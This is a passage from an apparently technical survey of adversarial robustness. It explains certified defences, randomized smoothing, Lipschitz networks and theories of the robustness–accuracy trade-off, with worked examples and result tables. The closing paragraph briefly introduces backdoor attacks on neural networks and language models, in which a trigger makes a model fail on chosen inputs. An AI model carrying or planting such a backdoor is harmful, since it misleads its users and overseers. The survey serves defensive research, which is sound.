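An attack finds one perturbation, so the loss it causes is at most the worst-case loss. A certified bound covers every perturbation in the set, but it can be too high because it may also allow for outputs that no perturbation can produce. Averaged over the data, the attack's loss and the certified bound give a lower and an upper bound on the robust risk.

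*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) reports both sides for MNIST handwritten digits, with ρ = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | Error without attack | Error under projected gradient descent | Certified upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the certified bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

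Of the 10,000 test images, the second network gets 411 wrong under attack and has certificates for 9,418, which leaves 171 undecided. Its true robust error on these images is therefore between 4.11 and 5.82 percent. The certified bound for the ordinary network is useless.

A network may also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 images with ρ = 2/255. The network classified 73.26 percent correctly under AutoAttack, but a verifier that spent up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2 percent of the first 500. A network of the same design, trained to make certification easier, had 70.71 percent accuracy under attack and 64.4 percent certified accuracy.

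Exact verification is possible in principle. Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. If a verifier fixes the sign of every unit's input, the network becomes linear and easy to check. But 100 units whose signs are unknown give up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, and the general problem is NP-complete. Practical verifiers split the problem into cases only where necessary, and use quicker, looser bounds to rule out as many cases as they can.

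### Interval bounds on a network with two hidden units

The simplest of these bounds tracks the range of every number in the network. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 1.

It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.8), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6. Suppose the adversary may change each input by up to ρ = 0.2.

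1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.
2. x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 1.4 and 2.2, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.6.
3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 1.4 and 2.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6.
4. The score is at least 1.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.2.

This bound is negative, so it doesn't certify the prediction, even though no permitted perturbation can change that prediction. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score equals 2x₂ − 1, which is never below 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is even higher.

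The bounds become loose in step 4 because they treat the two units as independent, although both share the same inputs. Here h₁ = 1.4 requires x₁ = 0.8, while h₂ = 0.6 requires x₁ = 1.2, so they cannot occur together. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### A tighter bound from convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter keep the linear relations between layers and loosen only the ReLUs. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph of max(0, z) has a corner. They replace it with the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle in which the output h satisfies

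h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Finding the lowest score under these constraints is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If the lowest score is positive, the prediction is safe, because the relaxed network's possible outputs include all those of the real one.

In the example, the input of the first unit is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. For the second unit, l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, and the top edge of the triangle is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. The score is lowest when h₂ is on that edge, which gives

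(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 1.15.

This function is linear, so the margin formula from robust optimisation applies. Its value at the original input is 0.5. The worst perturbation lowers it by ρ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, or 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.1, which certifies the prediction. This bound is 0.1 below the true minimum because, at the worst input (0.8, 0.6), the triangle allows h₂ to be 0.3 when its actual value is 0.2.

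A real network needs one linear program for every image and every wrong class, each with a variable for every unit, and solving them all takes far too long. Duality avoids this. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any permitted solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter show that the dual here has almost the same form as backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients, so a single backward pass gives a bound. The calculation above was such a pass, since it carried the weights 1 and −1 back from the score to the inputs, with a slope of 0.75 at the undecided unit. The same method gives l and u for each layer in turn.

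### Training on the bound

Wong and Kolter then put the worst-case scores into the loss function. This gives an upper bound on the loss under any permitted attack, and gradient descent can minimise that bound. Adversarial training addresses the same min-max problem but minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The main drawback was the amount of computation. Calculating the ranges required a pass through the network for every input dimension, plus one for every undecided unit. Training the small MNIST network took five hours on one graphics processor and used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet.

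In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained networks at about the same time on a different certificate, based on a semidefinite program (a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix). Their method covered only networks with one hidden layer, and guaranteed an MNIST error of at most 35 percent at ρ = 0.1. Wong and Kolter's bound of 5.82 percent is much lower, but it is for a larger, convolutional network. On networks with one hidden layer, Wong and Kolter's method gave a lower certified error than the semidefinite method but a higher ordinary error.

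These early bounds were of little use for networks that had not been trained with them. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented a tighter relaxation for any ReLU network. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had been trained without it.

A certificate can also help detect attacks on new inputs, whose labels are unknown. If the network's prediction for an input is certified at radius ρ, no alteration within ρ can have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. A system that flags every uncertified input will therefore catch every successful attack within ρ, though it will also raise some false alarms.

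### Why loose bounds train better networks

Training on looser bounds unexpectedly turned out to give better certified networks than training on tighter ones. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks on plain interval bounds and beat more sophisticated methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. Interval bounds can be very loose for an ordinary network, but training can change the network until they are tight.

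Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, review two explanations. One is that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and so harder to minimise. The other is that training on interval bounds produces networks whose bounds grow less from layer to layer. However, training on interval bounds also constrains the network too much, which reduces its accuracy.

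The best recent methods therefore minimise a mixture of the loss under attack and the interval bound. The mixture is not a guarantee, so a slower, more exact verifier has to certify the predictions after training. Melis and colleagues add a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. They train the new network to match, on the attacked image, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered image, while the interval bound keeps the new network verifiable.

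### A vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a new classifier from any existing one without analysing the inside of the network. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

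Suppose the original classifier assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability p, which is more than 1/2. These copies form a cloud around x, which a perturbation δ shifts. The certificate has to hold for the arrangement of classes in which A's probability falls the most. The ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's depends only on the position along δ, so in the worst case A occupies everything on x's side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary.

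Since a share p of the original cloud lies behind it, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(t) is again the share of a standard Gaussian below t. The perturbation brings the centre of the cloud closer by its length ‖δ‖, so A's share of the vote falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 could cut A's share from 90 to 61 percent, but A would still win. This one-sided formula allows for all the other votes going to a single rival. If the strongest rival is known to have at most 5 percent of the votes, a two-sided version raises the radius to 0.73.

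The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

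### From 49 to 71 percent on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 of them, each to be assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Each row of the table uses the best σ they found for its radius.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
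| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 could change each of 1,000 pixels by about eight steps on an 8-bit scale. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifier on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) removed this requirement by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then through a standard classifier. This raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 percent.

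### Why smoothing is weak against ℓ∞ perturbations

A certificate for an ℓ2 ball also covers any ℓ∞ perturbation that fits inside the ball. If each of d inputs changes by ρ, the perturbation has length ρ√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so √d is about 388. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 from the example therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0016, less than half a brightness step.

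A different type of noise would not help much. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no smoothing method can certify a useful ℓ∞ radius larger than order 1/√d if it relies only on the probability of the correct class. Blum, Dick and colleagues show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius ρ requires noise with a standard deviation of at least order ρ√d in nearly every pixel. For ρ = 8/255 and d = 150,528 inputs, ρ√d is about 12, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

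Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels partly repeat each other and averaging them cancels some of the noise. A method can also gather more information than a single probability by sampling from a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a technique that does this and can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, which would make up for the loss.

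### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. The Lipschitz constant K of a network is the most by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives an ℓ2 certificate from one ordinary run of the network:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (K√2).

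For K = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the radius is 0.14. Szegedy and colleagues' bound on K for AlexNet was about 800,000, which would make the radius uselessly small. Designers therefore use layers that can't magnify distances, so that K is at most 1 for the whole network.

Until recently, most such networks had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion. They used matrices that preserve lengths exactly, and found a way to maintain this property during training with little computation. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this type. Unlike smoothing, the method needs no sampling and its certificates hold with certainty.

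### The best certified accuracies of 2025 and 2026

As of June 2026, Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
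| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |

SortNet is an older network with limited sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm, and it still leads at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues improved on earlier ReLU networks by an average of only 0.37 percentage points. Differences this small may be due to chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. For its MNIST networks, the standard deviation of certified robustness exceeded the largest improvement in any of the 11 papers it surveyed. The problem is less severe in some settings. De Palma trained one method six times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and obtained a 95 percent confidence interval of only ±0.24 points. But De Palma also tuned the settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field,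 which tends to inflate the results.

Results for smoothing are harder to rank because they use different norms and datasets. On ImageNet, diffusion models remain hard to beat on certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times as fast but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 85.0 percent at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 77.0 percent at a radius of 3. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to the input. The method is light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, but it relies on a linear approximation of the network near each input, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of standard smoothing.

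Certified accuracy is still far below accuracy under attack. At ρ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model scores 73.71 percent against AutoAttack, 33 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. This gap overstates the effect of certification, because the adversarially trained model is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. When De Palma compared two networks of the same small design at this radius, the adversarially trained one scored 41.62 percent under attack, and the one trained for certification scored 36.80 percent. Much of the 33-point gap probably comes from how poorly certified ℓ∞ training has scaled so far.

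### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the perturbations in its set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 70.6 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but only 21.0 percent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with ρ = 8/255. The certificates are correct, but a perturbation that changes all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm about 12 times the certified radius. Wong and Kolter mention attacks that no small norm ball would cover, such as simple rotations of an image and glasses made to fool face recognition.

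A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only predictions that are both stable and correct, but researchers can check correctness only on labelled test data. With a new photograph, a user learns the radius within which the prediction cannot change, but not whether the prediction is correct.

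Even on test data, "correct" means that the prediction agrees with the recorded label. If someone labelled a picture of a cat as a dog and the network repeats the mistake, a certificate for "dog" counts as a success. The radius can cause a similar problem, because a certificate at ρ = 8/255 must also cover altered images that no longer match their labels, such as those Bartoldson and colleagues found. A certificate for a test input also doesn't show whether an adversary corrupted the training data, which requires a separate kind of proof.

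## From 2018: what robustness to test-time perturbation costs

Robust networks need more data and computation than ordinary ones, and they are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
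3. The available data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Only one of these can be the reason for a single, precisely defined task. For each of the first three, researchers in 2018 constructed artificial tasks where they could prove it was the reason. It is harder to say which of those tasks classifying photographs resembles.

### One example or a hundred

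Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An input of d numbers equals yθ plus noise, where θ is an unknown vector whose entries are about 1 in size. The noise's standard deviation σ grows as d^(1/4), which keeps ordinary learning about equally hard as d increases.

When d = 10,000 and σ = 5, a learner with one example (x, y) can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On new inputs, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But w is mostly noise, and its ℓ1 norm is about 41,000. An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of ρ = 0.3 can therefore lower the margin by about 12,000, which is enough to reverse most predictions. If the learner averages yx over 100 examples, the noise in w shrinks tenfold and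 the ℓ1 norm falls to about 10,000. The attack then lowers the margin by only 3,000.

In general, about ρ²√d examples are enough for robust learning in this model, while one is enough for ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method needs about that many for robust learning, up to a factor of log d. A few examples give little information about θ, so the learner's best estimate of it has small entries. If every entry is smaller than ρ, the adversary can subtract from each new input all the information about its class that the learner could get from the examples, and the learner can't tell the two classes apart. The same perturbation works against every learning method, which may help to explain why attacks transfer between models.

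The penalty depends on the type of data. In a second model, every input number is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each number to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. MNIST resembles this model, and building similar rounding into a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. On CIFAR-10 the rounding made no significant difference.

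An adversarially trained network fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, so it was large enough to be robust on the images it had seen. Yet it classified only 47 percent of attacked test images correctly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the lack of robustness to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

### Images without labels

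Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proposed training an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, using it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then training a robust classifier on all of them. In the Gaussian model, this method needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does. If the guesses are right two-thirds of the time, the average of the guessed label times x is roughly θ/3 plus noise. The factor of 1/3 doesn't change the direction of the weights, and more unlabelled inputs shrink the noise.

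Two other papers reached similar conclusions about the same model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that one labelled example is enough if there is sufficient unlabelled data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) finds that robust generalisation can become almost as easy as standard generalisation.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. Their network classified 62.5 percent of attacked test images correctly, compared with 55.4 percent for a leading method without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 percent. The robust second stage was essential, because ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4 percent accuracy on unaltered images but 0 percent under attack. On a set of house-number photographs, replacing the guessed labels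 with the true ones raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The extra images have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues prove that mixing in irrelevant images increases the number of relevant ones needed.

### Many weak clues

More data cannot help if no classifier is both accurate and robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with no such classifier. One input number equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are each Gaussian with mean m·y and standard deviation 1, where m is tiny.

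Suppose d = 10,000 and m = 0.03. A single weak number barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9 percent of the time. An adversary with ρ = 0.06 can shift every weak number against the label, which moves the mean of their average to −0.03y. The sign is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The strong number is 1 or −1, so the adversary cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack.

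No classifier can combine the two advantages. Suppose one is 99 percent accurate without an attack. The strong number indicates the wrong class in 5 percent of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of those, because its total error is 1 percent. So when the weak numbers and the strong one indicate different classes, it must usually follow the weak numbers. In the other 95 percent of cases, the adversary can shift the weak numbers to create the same disagreement, and the classifier will then be wrong at least four-fifths of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percent.

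This calculation assumes complete knowledge of the distribution, so the conflict remains with unlimited data. In experiments with little training data, however, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues found that this benefit disappeared as the training set grew, and that adversarial training then reduced ordinary accuracy.

The loss also occurs outside neural networks. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that combinations of decision trees lost accuracy as the training radius grew, except for a slight gain on one of three datasets.

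### TRADES: two kinds of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the errors a classifier makes without an attack from those an attack adds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that an adversary can push across its decision boundary, because they lie within ρ of it.

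Low natural error and low robust error can conflict. In a simple example, the line from 0 to 1 is divided into cells of width ρ whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 percent because every point is within ρ of a boundary. A classifier that always answers +1 has no boundary, so its robust error equals its natural error of 50 percent.

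The training method based on this decomposition is called TRADES. For each example it minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)), with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where f(x) is the vector of the network's outputs. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any change in the output when the input moves, and the designer chooses its weight β. Because the second term doesn't involve the label, it also suits unlabelled data, and Carmon and colleagues used it for their robust stage. On CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.031, a small network gave these results:

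| Weight β | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

At β = 1, the natural error was 13 percent and the boundary error 42 percent. A larger network trained with β = 6 reached 56.61 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 47.04 percent for the model of Mądry and colleagues, but was about two points less accurate on unaltered images. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only a quarter of a point.

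The decomposition holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show that a trade-off is unavoidable. If the classes are far enough apart, both terms can be zero. The training objective pulls the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong, a weakness that *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes.

### Are the classes far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off isn't inherent in real image data. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An input that an adversary moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

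Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest images with different labels were 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the 0.062 needed for robustness at ρ = 0.031. The other datasets were also sufficiently separated once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images. Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such separation, because Gaussian noise makes the classes overlap. Their proof also requires a perturbation radius at least as large as the distance between the class means.

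The proof is correct, but the measurements are weak evidence about photographs in general. Two photographs nearly always have a large ℓ∞ distance, because they need to differ a lot in only one pixel value. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test, although no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. With d = 10,000, any two inputs in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one number, while the adversary needs only ρ = 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover datasets and not the underlying distributions. The proof also assumes that the classifier is built using every possible member of each class, whereas a learner has only a sample.

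Their experiments better support the view that current training methods are at fault. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 83.51 percent of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is a standard way to narrow such gaps. It raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.58 to 52.32 percent, with a tiny gain in ordinary accuracy. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved ordinary accuracy but not robustness. The accuracy of all these networks on unaltered images remained well below the 93.81 percent achieved by ordinary training.

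### A robust classifier that no fast algorithm can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubted that a shortage of data was the main obstacle. If a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can test every candidate on the sample and keep the one with the smallest robust error. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for 2^d candidates it is proportional to d. But testing 2^d candidates would take impossibly long even for d = 100.

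They therefore looked for a task in which computation is the only obstacle. It extends the moment-matching construction that limits fast robust estimators of a mean, but hides two well-separated classes in a subspace of many dimensions instead of a small shift along one direction. The resulting task has three properties:

- A simple linear classifier can learn to sort unaltered inputs quickly from a moderate number of examples.
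- A moderate number of examples also determines a classifier that withstands large perturbations.
- A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, even for small perturbations and with extremely precise answers.

The linear classifier relies on a pattern that a small perturbation can destroy. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), constructed a task that is hard for all efficient algorithms if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The task's robust classifier withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs.

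The results prove that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning, but for tasks designed to be hard. They do not show that class information in photographs is hidden in a similar way.

### The law of robustness

A network must also have enough parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n noisy data points in d dimensions. "Fits" means that its average squared error on the training data is clearly below the noise level, so it has partly memorised the noise. If the inputs have length about 1, the model's sensitivity, measured by its Lipschitz constant K, must be at least of order

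√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With p = n and d = 10,000, K is at least of order 100. Keeping K near 1 takes about nd parameters, or d times as many as fitting the points without regard to smoothness.

The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over nearly all of the distribution. Such a function rarely gives clearly different answers to different inputs, so its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the law.

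The bound is nearly the best possible. A function that stores every data point and places a smooth bump at each one fits the data with K near 1, using n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. They took the dimension d to be between 15 and 150, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The law then requires 1 to 10 million parameters, and the networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the law requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, since they depend on a guess at the dimension and the law concerns ℓ2 sensitivity on training data, not ℓ∞ robustness on test data.

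The law doesn't guarantee that a large network will be robust, and a designer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the network fits the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough for some distributions that lack isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law from squared error to common classification losses. On CIFAR-10, size does not seem to be the main constraint, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holding network was too large for its data.

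### Learning from wrong labels

Tsipras and colleagues called their weak numbers "non-robust features", meaning patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, including Tsipras, tested whether real images contain them. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. In the new training set, an image that a person would see as a dog might be labelled "cat".

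A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class on the list, so a network that relied on the visible object would learn to answer wrongly every time. A network trained on this version still scored 43.7 percent. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify the classes in ordinary photographs. This would explain why attacks transfer, since different networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns.

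Critics replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn the true classes, so some adversarial examples are just faults of one network. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, without any adversarial perturbation, and suggested that the new network in the original experiment was partly copying the old one. The main finding, that small perturbations can carry useful information about the classes, still stands, but the replies weaken the claim that such information explains adversarial examples in general.

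*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that when the loss is a linear function of the features, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from the non-robust features. Deleting them removes the trade-off, but accuracy would fall unless a designer replaced them with robust features.

### Exponential misalignment

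Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for the cause in the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90 percent, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sampled this set by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed the threshold.

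They measured the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of the data. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, but variances of 100, 1 and 1 give only 1.04. A second measure compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

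The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for the photographs of one class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, even when the "class" was a string of meaningless letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if the set for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

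They tested this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had sets of lower dimension, and random images lay further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Their samples mostly looked like noise, but a few classes with unusually low dimension produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The correlation between dimension and robustness also held for ImageNet networks.

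The correlation is clear, but distance to the set and measured dimension are not independent. Random noise already fills all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change to any noise image is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples will still be almost pure noise, so their measured dimension will automatically be close to 3,072. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it represents human perception only by natural photographs. People would also recognise a cat in slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and these copies vary in every direction, though too little to raise the participation ratio much.

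### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. A larger training set needs a larger network to fit it smoothly, so shortages of data and parameters can occur together. The non-robust features account also fits the linearity argument of 2014, since both rely on many small effects that add up. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone cannot explain why robust networks compress the whole set of images they assign to a class. But a network that ignores these features would respond to fewer kinds of noise, which could also shrink the set.

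The accounts of Tsipras and of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn conflict for any one task and radius, since either no classifier is both accurate and robust or one exists and is hard to find. People can recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that such a classifier exists for small radii. At ρ = 8/255 some attacked images no longer match their labels, so a small part of the loss of accuracy on that benchmark is probably unavoidable.

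Adding data would help to separate the explanations. If data are the only shortage, more images should eventually close the gap in ordinary accuracy, whereas in the task of Tsipras and colleagues it never closes. So far, extra images have raised both ordinary and robust accuracy, but the best robust CIFAR-10 model is still about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. Adversarial training clearly achieves useful robust accuracy on photographs, which counts against the strongest computational explanation. In the task built by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, no efficient statistical query algorithm can achieve it. Computational limits could still be preventing further improvement.

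A more specific prediction of exponential misalignment is that training a network directly to shrink its perceptual manifolds should make it more robust. Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks, none of which had been trained this way, so their evidence cannot show whether high dimension causes fragility or merely accompanies it.

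## 2017 to 2026: poisoned neural networks and language models

The guarantees of robust statistics usually require that the inliers follow a well-behaved distribution and that the quantity to protect be an average, such as a mean or an expected loss. Text and photographs fit the first condition poorly. Backdoor attacks, which researchers began to study in deep networks in 2017, can succeed without raising the expected loss much, because the attacker wants the model to fail only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger.

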